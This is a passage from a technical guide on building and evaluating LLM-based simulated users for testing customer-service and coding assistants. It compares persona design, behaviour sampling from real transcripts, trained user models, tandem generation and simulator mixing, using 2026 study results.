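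Until someone runs that experiment, the safest persona is short and consists mainly of instructions about how to behave. Background details are worth adding when they affect the task, such as a customer's basic English or old phone.

### Choosing the axes

Developers can best find axes by looking at the points in a conversation where users could reasonably do different things. In a shop's conversations, these include the opening message, a question the customer can't answer, an error and a refusal. At each point, the developer can ask what they would need to know about the customer to predict the next message. For a refusal, that might be whether the customer minds arguing and how much time they have.

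A language model can suggest candidate axes, but it chooses differently from people. In the sitcom study by Su, Zhou and colleagues, goals made up 4.2% of the facts that people listed and 11% to 21% of those that models listed. Attributes made up 6.0% for people and 12% to 40% for models. Goals make poor axes because all the simulated users should pursue the same ones. Su, Zhou and colleagues suggest having models propose many candidates, using a filter to remove duplicates, and letting people make the final choice.

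People don't fully agree on what matters either. On average, only 59% of one annotator's facts overlapped with those of the others, so it is worth having two or three people choose axes separately and then discuss the differences.

A useful axis also has to be visible in a transcript. "Leaves after the second refusal" is easy to check, whereas "values fairness" could lead to almost any behaviour. Two or three such axes are enough to start with, and each should vary independently. Politeness and willingness to insult the agent, for example, should count as one axis.

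### How many personas to draw

The number of personas needed depends on what the simulated population is for. In a pilot study of survey simulation, Lee and colleagues found that results largely stopped improving beyond 30 personas per demographic group. However, they were estimating each group's average answers, which takes far fewer personas than including every rare type of person.

To find a behaviour that 2% of users show, a developer needs about 150 random draws for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the developer writes the behaviour into a persona, one simulated user is enough. For stress tests, writing personas from the axes is therefore more efficient than sampling them at random. Eight to sixteen users can cover two axes well, but a third axis with four levels brings the number of combinations to 64. If that is too many to run, quasi-random sampling can pick a smaller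 set that includes every level of each axis.

When the total number of conversations is fixed, using more personas also means repeating each one fewer times. With 300 personas and 300 conversations, the simulated users appear most varied, but researchers can't tell a persona's effect from chance. With 30 personas and ten conversations each, they can, and they can replace personas that turn out to behave alike.

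### Checking that a persona changed behaviour

The simplest check compares three versions of the same user, with a trait set low, set high and left out. Suppose a developer runs 20 conversations with each version, in which the agent refuses a refund. Customers with low patience leave after the refusal in 16 conversations, while those with high patience and those with no patience setting each leave in one. The low setting changes the customer's behaviour, but the high setting produces the same kind of customer as leaving the trait out, because the model is patient by default.

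The same conversations can show whether a trait affects other behaviour. If the impatient customers also disclose less than the others, although all the prompts describe disclosure in the same way, the model is linking impatience with secrecy. The simulated population then lacks impatient customers who explain everything at once, even though the persona set includes one.

Another easy check is to score each transcript against a different user's persona. If transcripts fit the wrong persona as well as the right one, the personas made no difference that the score can detect. Huang and colleagues recommend that future research include comparisons with shuffled personas and with no persona.

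These checks should use conversations rather than questionnaires. On 140 matched tasks, GPT-6 Astra passed 85.0% as surveys and 85.7% as chats, but its results differed on 27 tasks. Some of these differences are due to chance, since two other models often got different results when they repeated the chat tasks.

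## Sampling behaviour found in real conversations

A developer who writes personas has to guess how customers differ and how common each kind of customer is. Transcripts of real conversations contain evidence of both. Several methods published in 2026 extract this evidence and use it to specify which behaviour the model should show, so that it doesn't revert to its default behaviour.

### From transcripts to one simulated user

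In *Mine, Sample, Render*, published in October 2026, a language model first compares the conversations within many small sets and lists behaviours that some of the users share or that differ between users. It merges behaviours that mean the same thing, then labels every conversation with the behaviours it contains. This produces a table with a row for each conversation and a column for each behaviour. Triaridis and colleagues obtained a compact list of 84 behaviours from 600 WildChat conversations about coding, and a detailed list of 465 from the same conversations with a different prompt.

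The next stage samples a combination of behaviours from this table. Copying a random row would always give a realistic combination but never a new one. Drawing each behaviour separately would give new combinations but lose the connections between behaviours. The sampler therefore goes through the behaviours in random order and checks how common each one is among the conversations that match its choices so far. If n of N matching conversations show a behaviour, the simulated user gets it with probability

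(n + 1) / (N + 2)

The added constants keep a behaviour possible even if no matching conversation shows it. When too few conversations match, the sampler ignores the earlier choices that least help predict the behaviour being sampled.

Suppose a shop has 300 labelled conversations and requires at least ten matches. The sampler might build a customer as follows:

1. Of the 300 customers, 120 are terse, so the probability is 121/302, or 40%. The draw makes this customer terse.
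2. Of the 120 terse customers, 72 dispute a refusal. The probability is 73/122, or 60%, and this customer will dispute one.
3. Of those 72, five write in capitals. The probability is only 6/74, or 8%, but the draw comes up yes.
4. Only five conversations now match. To decide whether the customer gives the order number at the start, the sampler ignores the capitals and returns to the 72. Of these, 18 gave the number at the start, so the probability is 19/74, or 26%. This customer doesn't.

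In the last stage, the simulator receives these four behaviours and the user's goal, such as exchanging a chair. It might open with "NEED TO SWAP A CHAIR" and give the order number only when the agent asks. Perhaps none of the 300 real customers did all four things. To avoid impossible combinations, a language model checks the list in advance for contradictory pairs of behaviours.

Drawing behaviours separately ignores the connections between them, which can misrepresent the population as a whole. If 90 of the 300 customers dispute a refusal, drawing separately would make 12% of simulated customers both terse and argumentative (0.4 × 0.3), but the real share is 24% (72 of 300).

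### How much sampled behaviour narrows the gap

Triaridis and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 other coding conversations, grouping users by behaviour as in the comparison of 24 simulators. With GPT-5.5 as the simulator and only a user goal in the prompt, the JS divergence from real users was 0.517. Sampling behaviours from the compact list reduced the divergence to 0.309 and, as described earlier, raised coverage from 63% to 78%. With PersonaHub personas, the divergence was 0.537, slightly worse than with the goal alone, even though the researchers had selected personas suited to coding.

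Three other models improved more, from 0.61–0.64 to 0.30–0.37. The detailed list was not consistently better than the compact one.

GPT-5 mini's divergence fell only from 0.587 to 0.532, and its coverage had also improved little. The same model had found the behaviours in the transcripts, so it could recognise them but apparently couldn't act them out well. A developer should therefore run each instruction a few times and check that the behaviour appears before generating thousands of conversations.

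The prompt and the user goal may matter as much as the sampled behaviours. In the earlier comparison by Mehri and colleagues, GPT-5.4 scored 0.248 on the same 5,000 conversations without any sampled behaviour, better than every result here. The two studies used different assistants and goals, so their scores aren't directly comparable. The earlier prompt already told simulated users to type lazily and spread information over several turns, while the newer study cut each goal to about 40 words and left out code and detailed requirements. Some of the improvement from sampling may therefore make up for a weaker starting point.

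### Searching for instructions that produce human-like users

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* uses real conversations to judge personas after a model has written them. Its method, Persona Policies (May 2026), uses a program to write several sets of behavioural instructions for each task while leaving the user goal unchanged. As with Persona Generators, an automated search improves the program's code, but this search selects for resemblance to real users as well as variety.

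The program describes users by behavioural axes that are either on or off. The search began with four axes (terse, sceptical, frustrated and ambiguous) and could change them. To score a version of the program, the researchers ran conversations with its simulated users and turned each user's messages into the 19-number fingerprint described earlier. Eight of the numbers measure communication style, three measure disclosure, five measure clarification and three measure reactions to errors.

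A classifier trained on real users and default simulated ones then estimated how likely each fingerprint was to come from a real user. Because such a classifier can't detect a lack of variety, the score also included the coverage measure described earlier. Gemini 3 Flash rewrote the program for up to 70 rounds, guided by the scores and by written criticism of the best and worst conversations.

The table shows results for held-out τ²-bench Retail tasks, with Qwen3-Next-80B playing the customer.

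| Source of users | Human-likeness | Coverage | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default simulator | 0.107 | 0.046 | 0.077 |
| Personas from one direct prompt | 0.291 | 0.100 | 0.196 |
| Persona Policies before the search | 0.356 | 0.017 | 0.186 |
| Persona Policies after the search | 0.784 | 0.602 | 0.693 |
| Real people | 0.953 | 0.614 | 0.783 |

The near tie with real people on coverage overstates the simulator's performance, because the simulator had ten personas for each task, compared with three real people. The improvement over the default simulator is still large, and it also appeared with two other models, which reached averages of 0.633 and 0.586.

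Prompting the model directly for personas helped little, probably because the model was never shown how real customers write or how its personas differed from them. The program had the same problem before the search. Its instructions contrasted terse customers with ones who used long sentences, unnecessary words and emojis, although people in these tasks averaged about nine words per message. Personas spread between those two extremes can miss most real customers. On coding tasks, direct prompting even reduced coverage, from 0.574 to 0.347.

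The search replaced general traits with instructions for particular moments, such as leaving the order number out of the first message or answering only one question at a time. A second search that began with polite, forthcoming, trusting and patient users did slightly better than the original, so the friction must have come from the comparison with real conversations rather than from starting with difficult customers.

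### Whether people notice the difference

In a blinded test, 16 annotators read 87 retail conversations and judged whether each customer was human. They judged 80.4% of the Persona Policies customers to be human, compared with 80.0% of the real ones and 46.5% of the default simulated ones. This is good evidence that individual Persona Policies customers are believable, but it doesn't measure how much they vary.

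The classifier score has a weakness too, because the search optimised the same 19 features that the researchers then used to measure success. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) points out this bias in a comparison of several methods. But when GPT-5.4 mini played the customer, Persona Policies also did best in a test where a language model tried to tell simulated users from real ones, so its advantage doesn't come only from the chosen features.

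The researchers also tested whether training with more varied simulated users improves an agent. They trained one version of a Gemma 4 agent on conversations with default simulated customers and another on the same amount of data from a mixture that included Persona Policies customers. On 40 retail tasks, the mixture raised average success with four kinds of deliberately difficult simulated customer from 21.3% to 25.0%.

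They then had 36 people play customers in 239 live chats without knowing which agent they had. The agent trained on the mixture succeeded in 36.4% of its chats and took unwanted actions in 10.2%, compared with 29.5% and 18.6% for the other agent. These results are promising but uncertain. Assuming the chats are independent, the 95% interval for the difference in success runs from about −5 to 19 percentage points. The interface also released facts gradually and suggested what the customer might feel or want next, so the study's design partly shaped how participants behaved.

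### Using profiles of individual people

A developer can also base each simulated user on one real person from the transcripts. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *RealUserSim*, had GPT-4o write profiles of 7,275 WildChat users. Each profile lists up to 15 commands, usually with examples from the person's own messages. One command is to request more options when unsatisfied, with the example "share 10 more". The example shows how strongly to express the habit. Drawing a complete profile at random keeps a person's habits together, but it can't produce a combination that nobody in the collection has.

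The examples are meant to prevent what Zhu and colleagues call directive amplification, where a model exaggerates a hand-written instruction. When τ-bench told the customer to be extremely distraught, GPT-4o wrote that it was really upset, while Llama 3 70B added stage directions about sobbing. Across the benchmark, such instructions raised GPT-5 mini's average message length from 514 to 1,218 characters and its rate of frustrated language from 2.1% to 16.7%. GPT-4o's rate rose only from 0.9% to 1.2%. The same persona can therefore produce very different customers depending on the model. Exaggeration might help explain why GPT-5 mini gained so little from sampled behaviours, though nobody has tested this.

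Real examples alone may not be enough to make simulated users realistic. In tests with a search assistant, *AutoSim* (2026) gave the simulator real, terse messages to imitate, but a classifier could still tell simulated sessions from real ones with an AUC of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

To test their profiles, Zhu and colleagues simulated 600 WildChat conversations and used a language model to judge whether each simulated user matched the original on five aspects. The average match rate rose from 24.2% without a profile to 45.3% with one. Technical knowledge matched about 93% of the time in both cases, which raises both averages. On the other four aspects, which include patience, writing style and how users share information, the average rose from about 7% to 33%.

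On τ-bench, the profiles lowered the agent's success rate by 3.2 percentage points for airline tasks and 3.5 for retail tasks, averaged over six simulators. But results varied by 8.0 and 5.9 points between runs with different random profiles, so these drops could be due to chance. Some failures happened because the simulated customer left out task details. One terse customer asked the agent to cancel the reservations "as listed", and the agent cancelled four instead of two. A real customer might be this vague, but the developer needs to decide whether such a conversation still tests the original goal.

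Real profiles don't always widen the range of behaviour either. When Kantharuban and Mueller applied the WildChat profiles to customer-service tasks, coverage on the 19 features rose from 0.36 to 0.47 with Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite but fell from 0.64 to 0.55 with GPT-5.4 mini. Their own method, CUE, turns conversations into lists of numbers, samples new lists from the same distribution, and translates those into commands. It reached 0.83 with both models, perhaps partly because its training data included many customer-service conversations. For a shop, the source of the profiles may matter as much as the sampling method.

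### Learning to describe a user

A description of a user can seem accurate and still make a simulator behave unlike that user. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) therefore evaluates descriptions by the conversations they produce. A language model reads a real conversation and describes the user's task and behaviour separately. A simulator follows the description, and a judge compares the resulting conversation with the original and explains what the description missed. The first model then rewrites the description.

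Running a full conversation for every correction takes a lot of computation, so the researchers trained a small model, UserRepGen-4B, to produce the improved description immediately. They call this hindsight distillation because the model learns from problems that only became visible after a simulation.

On a judge's scale from 1 to 10, descriptions from the untrained model scored 3.41, those from GPT-5.5 scored 3.90, and those from UserRepGen-4B scored 4.95. The trained model replaced vague labels such as "goal-oriented" with habits that a simulator could reproduce. It also described what users don't do, such as stating all their requirements at the start.

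These scores come from recreating the conversation that the description was based on. A harder test used 147 people who each had at least two conversations. The simulator received the task from one of a person's conversations and a behaviour description based on either another of their conversations or a stranger's. A stranger's description worked much better than none, and the person's own was only modestly better than a stranger's. Most of the benefit therefore came from making the simulator less like an assistant, and a smaller part came from capturing the individual.

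Adding UserRepGen-4B's behaviour descriptions to the tasks it wrote also reduced the JS divergence between the original and simulated user populations, from 0.354 to 0.273. But this test sorted only 700 conversations into 500 groups. If the groups are about equally common, chance alone would produce a divergence of roughly 0.2, so these figures can't be compared with those from 5,000 conversations. Also, 200 of the 700 original conversations were themselves simulated, which makes the result weaker evidence about real people.

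### Testing profiles in new situations

In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked which information about people remains useful when the situation changes. They used records of three economic games, whose rules are easy to change. In one, participants repeatedly decided how much to contribute to a shared account. In another, they bargained over chips with private values. In the third, two players each requested an amount of money and could earn a bonus that depended on both requests.

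A language model scored each participant from 0 to 10 on features such as willingness to make promises, but only when the record contained direct evidence. The researchers tested each feature in simulations and stopped adding features once the match with human results no longer improved. They then applied the chosen features to games with new participants and new rules, using the earlier participants' profiles.

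In the table, a score of 100 means the simulated outcomes are about as close to the human ones as another human sample would be. A score of 0 means they are only as close as those from an uninformed baseline, such as random choice.

| Profile | Shared account | Bargaining | Money requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | 40.5 | 12.2 |
| Best single feature | 65.5 | 77.5 | 73.5 |
| All features | 62.5 | 53.1 | 70.8 |

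In the shared account game, the best feature was how sharply a person cut contributions after others behaved badly. The best general-purpose persona collection scored 18.6 on this game, and Nemotron personas scored −1.5. Profiles with every feature had no clear advantage in any game. The detailed behaviour list similarly had no consistent advantage in the coding test.

Profiles transferred less well between different kinds of game, and some made predictions worse than having no profile. Developers should therefore be cautious about using coding conversations to simulate shop customers. For refund tasks, it would make sense to start with how people react to a refusal and add other behaviours only if they improve the match. But Na and colleagues compared outcomes such as earnings and requested amounts, so their results don't show whether this approach would reproduce the course of a conversation.

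### What sampling from transcripts costs

All of these methods need a corpus, which a new product doesn't have. But the corpus doesn't have to be enormous. *Mine, Sample, Render* used 600 conversations to find behaviours, and Persona Policies used 222 human conversations for its retail search. Labelling transcripts and running simulations takes additional work.

The simulated population also inherits gaps in the corpus. Zhu and colleagues kept only conversations with at least three substantial turns, and Mehri and colleagues required at least four messages from the user, so neither collection can show how often people leave after the first answer. Sampling can combine known behaviours in new ways, but it can't add any that the corpus or the labelling missed.

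The weather experiment by Triaridis and colleagues shows both problems. The source reports contained no fog or storms, so the method couldn't learn them. It also failed to identify "windy" as a separate condition, although 24 of the 300 source reports were based on it. Even when the researchers sampled from the known combinations for 2016, the reports covered only 83% of the combinations that occurred in 2017. A developer can add missing behaviours by hand, but will then have to guess their frequencies.

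A user's behaviour in a recorded conversation also depends on the assistant they were talking to. Suppose a customer left after four messages because the assistant had made two mistakes. A simulated customer with the label "leaves after four messages" will also leave an assistant that makes no mistakes. "Leaves after the second mistake" is a better label because it describes how the customer responds to the assistant. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) found that simulators trained with descriptions of whole conversations averaged 5.2 or 6.0 turns, depending on the description, compared with 4.3 for real users. Developers should check conversation length even when the descriptions come from real data.

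Detailed profiles also create a privacy risk. Mehri and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 mini to find another conversation by the same person among four candidates. It chose correctly 44.2% of the time with full conversations and 51.0% with UserRepGen-4B's behaviour descriptions, compared with 25% for guessing. Removing the topic from a transcript therefore doesn't make the user anonymous. The WildChat profiles that contain people's own words are riskier still.

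A good score may also come partly from copying the reference. In 530 of the 600 tests by Zhu and colleagues, the profile drew at least partly on the conversation it was supposed to reproduce. The researchers removed examples taken from that conversation but kept the commands. This reduces copying of phrases, but a command can still reveal how the person behaved in that conversation.

### Keeping the people used for improvement and evaluation apart

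A developer should split the data by person before extracting any behaviour. Splitting by conversation can put the same customer in both sets, so a simulator may score well by repeating that customer's habits.

One way to divide 1,000 customers is into three sets:

- Conversations from 600 customers provide the behaviours, their frequencies and any examples.
- Those from another 200 help the developer choose between prompts, behaviour lists and models.
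- Those from the last 200 provide the final score, and the developer doesn't use them for any earlier decision.

All of a customer's conversations belong in the same set. If the developer changes the simulator after seeing the final score, the next evaluation needs new customers.

Existing studies have managed this separation to different degrees. Persona Policies split its WildChat data by user and its coding data by software project, but its τ²-bench data by task. The τ²-bench data contain 495 customer-service conversations from 451 people, so some people may be in both sets. Triaridis and colleagues removed duplicate conversations, which doesn't ensure that different people wrote the remaining ones. WildChat's hashed IP addresses make a perfect split by user difficult.

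Splitting the data by person doesn't test whether the simulator works in a new situation. If the developer expects the assistant or the shop's rules to change, the final set should also come from a later period or a different version of the assistant. The final evaluation should include at least one measure that the developer did not optimise, such as blinded human judgements for a method tuned on word counts.

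To detect copying, the developer can measure the distance from each simulated customer to the most similar person in the first set, then do the same for each real customer in the final set. If the simulated customers are much closer to the first set than the real ones are, the method is probably reproducing individuals. Rare behaviour is hard to check with a small final set. Among 200 customers, a behaviour with a true rate of 2% will appear about four times, too few to tell whether the simulator reproduces its frequency.

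## Choosing, training and combining the models that play users

A developer can keep the persona fixed and change the model that plays it, or change how that model generates text. Some of these changes require only one setting or an extra line in a prompt, while others require thousands of real conversations and a training run.

### Raising the temperature

There is little evidence that raising the temperature produces different kinds of user, although it requires no extra resources. In the experiments described earlier, a higher temperature made invented personas worse and added less variety with a chat template than without one. Those experiments covered single outputs, not users over several turns.

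Raising the temperature is riskier in conversations, because a strange message stays in the transcript and later messages build on it. A simulated customer who names the wrong item once may argue about that item until the end. A higher temperature also makes reruns of the same persona vary more, so the population's total diversity can rise while the personas become harder to tell apart. Developers who try this should raise the temperature in small steps and stop when customers start losing track of their goals.

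### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Verbalized sampling prompts a model for several answers and a probability for each, then draws one of them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates it with a request for five jokes about coffee and their probabilities. If the agent has refused a customer's refund request, the model might list the customer's possible reactions as accepting the decision (50%), asking for a reason (25%), demanding a manager (15%) and leaving (10%). The developer's code draws one reaction, and the simulator writes a message to match.

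Drawing a new reaction at every turn could make a simulated customer furious in one message and cheerful in the next, so it is probably better to draw one reaction to refusals before the conversation starts and keep it. The percentages are only the model's guesses about customers, so they can't replace real frequencies. A developer who wants coverage can ignore them and use each reaction equally often.

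The method did well in the charity conversations by Zhang and colleagues, but a potential donor differs from a customer whose assistant keeps making mistakes.

The probabilities requested in verbalized sampling may not matter much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for many answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the range with the plain request and 77.6% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. Llama 8B covered 92.4% and 89.3%, respectively. Another version of the verbalized sampling prompt raised GPT-4o's coverage to 87.2%, so part of the difference comes from how the prompt is set up. Much of the benefit may come from listing several answers together, which lets the model avoid repeating itself.

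*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) moves this kind of control into training. Its method, MoDA, trains a model to vary its answers according to "mode tokens", markers in the input that each select a way of answering. In principle, a developer could give each simulated customer a different marker.

### Training a model to write users' messages

Naous and colleagues trained UserLM-8b to write the user's messages in a conversation instead of the assistant's. They took 384,336 English conversations from WildChat and had GPT-4o summarise in general terms what each user wanted. A conversation with three user messages provides four training examples. In the first, the model receives only the summary and must write the opening message. In the next two, it also receives the conversation so far and must write the next user message. In the last, it must produce a marker that ends the conversation. Training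 raises the probability the model assigns to what the real user did at each point.

The summaries are deliberately vague. When a summary contained every detail, the model just repeated it, and without any summary a developer couldn't direct the model to a task. The researchers started from a base version of Llama because tuned versions learned to predict users' messages less well. The larger tuned model was a worse starting point than the smaller one.

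UserLM-8b was less prone than GPT-4o to some of the assistant habits that make simulated users behave alike. It scored 63.5 out of 100 at recognising where real users had ended their conversations, while GPT-4o scored 1.4. When the assistant couldn't answer a question and suggested another activity, UserLM-8b kept to its original request 94.7% of the time, compared with 71.0% for GPT-4o.

The researchers then had simulated users bring 65 maths and coding tasks to an assistant. UserLM-8b's conversations ranged from 2.1 to 6.7 turns, compared with 4.0 to 5.4 when GPT-4o played the user. The assistant's score fell from 74.6% with GPT-4o to 57.4% with UserLM-8b, which Naous and colleagues regard as the more realistic estimate. But UserLM-8b added demands that weren't in the task, such as a particular function name, at a rate of 43.8%, compared with 1.1% for GPT-4o. It also revealed less of the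 required information, about 76% compared with 85%. Some of the assistant's failures may therefore come from a changed or incomplete task, and the experiment had no human users for comparison.

### Training a model to infer what users think

Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *HumanLM* that a model trained to imitate people's words may learn superficial habits, such as using emojis, and still get their opinions wrong. They train their model to describe the state of mind behind a reply: the person's beliefs, goals, values, stance, emotion and way of communicating.

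For each training example, the model writes several descriptions of one of these aspects. A second language model compares each description with what the real person wrote and scores it from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning then makes the high-scoring descriptions more likely. The model also receives scores for complete replies, which it writes after reasoning about the person's state of mind.

In a test with 111 people who each wrote their own reply to a Reddit post, HumanLM's reply was the most similar of three to the person's own in 41.4% of cases, compared with 30.6% for the model it was trained from. The benefit was small on conversations with AI assistants, where HumanLM scored 6.08 out of 100 for matching the real reply and a model trained with reinforcement learning on complete replies alone scored 5.83. UserLM-8b scored 2.47.

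UserLM-8b could score low without producing a worse population, because comparing one simulated reply with one real reply favours the most likely reply. Suppose 60% of customers accept a refusal and 40% dispute it. A simulator that always accepts matches a random customer 60% of the time, while one with the correct proportions matches only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Training for such a score therefore pushes a model towards always accepting, unless the profile or the conversation reveals which kind of customer it is playing. UserLM-8b's training doesn't, because it rewards predicting real messages, and the best possible prediction is their true distribution. Wu and colleagues leave diversity to future work.

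### Why trained users struggle with detailed tasks

UserLM-8b and HumanLM-opinion, the version of HumanLM for Reddit users' opinions, came fairly close to real users on WildChat but not on τ-bench. HumanLM-opinion had the lowest index in the main results of *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, and UserLM-8b's index of 62.0 was well below the best prompted model's.

The problem lies in the information-sharing part of the index, where UserLM-8b scored 50.8 and HumanLM-opinion scored 19.5, against GPT-4o's 84.4. UserLM-8b scored better than GPT-4o for reactions to errors, with 80.0 against 72.4.

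A τ-bench customer has a name, an order number and preferences that depend on what the agent says. Mei Davis, for example, wants whichever option saves more. UserLM-8b was trained on one-line summaries, so it learned to make up the details. That suits an open-ended chat, but a simulated customer can't return an item with an invented order number. UserLM-8b also sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. HumanLM-opinion was trained on Reddit data, which doesn't teach it to withhold an order number until someone asks. Both models are also small, which may add to their difficulty with complex instructions.

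UserLM-8b also had an advantage on WildChat. Mehri and colleagues used Naous and colleagues' version of the dataset, including its GPT-4o-written goals, so UserLM-8b received goals in the form it had trained on. About 90% of the conversations in that version were in its training set, so if Mehri and colleagues sampled evenly, it had already seen about the same share of the real conversations in the test. This advantage can't explain HumanLM-opinion's good result on coding, which suggests that learning from people can carry over to a different kind of conversation when the instructions are simple.

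Prompting a stronger model to act as people do on τ-bench isn't an easy alternative. A prompt for GPT-5 mini based on the researchers' own findings moved some behaviours closer to the human rates but lowered the overall index on 50 tasks from 70.9 to 64.6.

### Letting a base model write and a tuned model choose

Base models, which Kang and colleagues call persona mixture models, match the text of real users well without further training because they can still imitate many different people. A short description such as "a retired teacher" fits many people, so two runs can produce different teachers. This variation is useful for simulating a population. To keep one teacher consistent, the developer has to keep in the prompt everything the teacher has already revealed, or start with a long life story or samples of one person's messages.

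Base models also wander off topic and forget what the user wanted. Kang and colleagues therefore propose tandem models, which divide the work:

1. A base model reads the conversation as a plain transcript and writes several possible next messages.
2. A tuned model reads the same conversation and judges which of them fit.
3. The tuned model picks one and has to copy it exactly, so it can't rewrite the message in an assistant's style.

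The table shows results with a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Variety is the Vendi score of eight messages written for the same point in a conversation, so its maximum is 8. Resemblance is the MAUVE score, whose maximum is 1.

| Conversations | Measure | Base model | Tandem | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Variety | 6.2 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Reddit | Resemblance | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
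| WildChat | Variety | 6.0 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| WildChat | Resemblance | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| Travel and restaurant booking | Variety | 5.1 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Travel and restaurant booking | Resemblance | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.67 |

The tandem was less varied than its base model on all five collections. On WildChat, it was even less varied than the tuned model but far closer to real users, so the tuned model's extra variety was mostly unlike that of real users. In booking conversations, the tandem's order of requests and answers was also closer to people's. Its distance from them, measured on sequences of three acts, was 0.280, compared with 0.330 for the base model alone.

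These gains depend on the model that writes the messages. When a tuned Qwen model both wrote and chose them, variety on Reddit was only 3.1. When a Qwen base model wrote the messages, resemblance on the booking conversations fell from 0.71 to 0.40 once the selector was added.

How the tuned model selects from the base model's candidate messages also affects the range of behaviour. Suppose the base model's customers leave after a refusal 20% of the time, and the selector chooses from eight candidates. If it always picks a candidate in which the customer keeps talking, the customer leaves only when all eight candidates do, which almost never happens. In one of the two versions that Kang and colleagues describe, the selector instead takes the first candidate that passes a checklist. If leaving passes, one customer in five still leaves. A developer should therefore use the selector to reject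 broken messages, such as those that contradict the goal, rather than to pick the best one.

The tests replaced single messages in real conversations, so they don't show whether a tandem customer would still be trying to exchange the chair after ten messages of its own. This matters because forgetting the goal is one of the faults the selector is supposed to correct.

### Fine-tuning towards the right amount of variety

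A simulated population can also vary too much. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure this by how often two independent answers to the same question are identical. If p is the share of people who give each answer and q is the model's probability for it, the collision ratio is

R = (the sum of q² over all answers) / (the sum of p² over all answers)

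A ratio of 1 means the model varies as much as people do. A ratio above 1 means it repeats itself too much, and a ratio below 1 means it varies too much. Suppose real customers accept in 50% of cases, dispute in 30% and leave in 20%. Two random customers then react alike 38% of the time. If the model's rates are 78%, 17% and 5%, two of its simulated customers react alike 64% of the time, so the ratio R is about 1.7.

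Four small chat models were fine-tuned on answers to three large opinion surveys, with each respondent's demographic group in the prompt. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, where 1 is the human level. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was already close to 1, and a small amount of fine-tuning made it worse, raising its ratio to 2.22 on one survey. With more than about 3,000 examples, all four models stayed within 10% of the human level on every survey.

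They repeated the experiment with people's solutions to programming problems, measuring how similar the programs' structures were. Here two of the four models started out too repetitive and the others too varied. With enough human examples, all four moved closer to the human level of variety.

A mathematical bound supports this pattern. The chance that two answers match differs between the model and people by at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. At a divergence of 0.01, for instance, the difference is at most 0.1. A model that learns the human distribution well enough must therefore get the amount of variety right. With little data, the model can be too repetitive or too varied, because random differences between training runs increase repetition, while giving common answers too little probability can reduce it.

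Olmo 3's loss of diversity during supervised fine-tuning probably doesn't contradict this, because the model imitated two other models rather than many people.

A population with a ratio of 1 can still be unrealistic. If 50% of simulated customers left, 30% accepted and 20% disputed the refusal, R would be 1 although every share was wrong. The survey results are also medians, so the model may still vary too much on some questions and too little on others. Both experiments used single answers or programs, whereas a simulated customer makes a series of connected choices.

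### When two simulators are better than one

Mehri and colleagues tried combining existing simulators by picking one of two models at random for each conversation. The table shows JS divergence from real users, where a lower value means a closer match.

| Pair | Coding: better model alone | Coding: pair | Writing: better model alone | Writing: pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 | 0.246 | 0.226 | 0.466 | 0.459 |
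| gpt-oss-120b and gemma-4-31B-it | 0.297 | 0.288 | 0.537 | 0.514 |
| gemma-4-31B-it and UserLM-8b | 0.297 | 0.270 | 0.411 | 0.441 |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.479 | 0.491 |
| gemma-4-31B-it and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.297 | 0.346 | 0.545 | 0.572 |

The best pair on coding closed only about a tenth of the gap left after allowing for chance differences between real users. The last pair did worse than Gemma alone, which Mehri and colleagues attribute to the two models being similar.

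Adding a simulator that behaves differently from the others doesn't reliably make a pair better either. The researchers paired each of the two most distinctive simulators, UserLM-8b and GPT-5.4 mini, with four strong models. Over the two tasks, the pair beat its better member in only nine of 16 comparisons.

For example, suppose 60% of real customers accept a refusal and 40% dispute it. When model A plays the customers, 90% accept, and when model B does, 30% accept. Using each model for half of the conversations gives 60%, because A's customers are too compliant and B's are too argumentative. If model C, whose customers accept 80% of the time, replaces B, the mixture gives 85%, which is worse than C alone. A's and C's customers both accept too often, and any mixture of the two models gives a rate between 80% and 90%.

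A mixture therefore helps when the models' errors go in opposite directions. For two behaviours, the share of conversations that A should play is

(real rate − B's rate) / (A's rate − B's rate)

If real customers accepted 75% of the time, A should play 75% of the conversations. If the calculated share for A is below 0 or above 1, no mixture of the two can match the real rate. With many behaviours, one share can't correct every error, so the developer has to try several and compare each mixture with real conversations.

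Without real conversations to compare against, a developer can see that two models differ but not whether their errors cancel out. Mixing the models can still widen coverage, because the mix includes any behaviour that either model shows. It can't add behaviour that both lack, and it also includes both models' mistakes, such as UserLM-8b's invented details.

### Choosing between prompting, training and mixing

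The choice depends mainly on how detailed the user goals are and how many real conversations the developer has.

| Goals and data | Where to start |
|---|---|
| Detailed goals, no real conversations | Prompt a capable chat model with stated behaviours. Use verbalized sampling to find reactions that nobody has thought of, and add a second model only for coverage |
| Detailed goals, a few hundred real conversations | Prompt with behaviours sampled from those conversations. Mix two models if their errors go in opposite directions |
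| Open-ended chat, few or no real conversations | Try UserLM-8b or a tandem model alongside a prompted one, and check how often each loses the goal |
| Thousands of real conversations | Fine-tune a base model on them, with goals as detailed as those in the tests. Keep it only if it beats the prompted model on people it hasn't seen |

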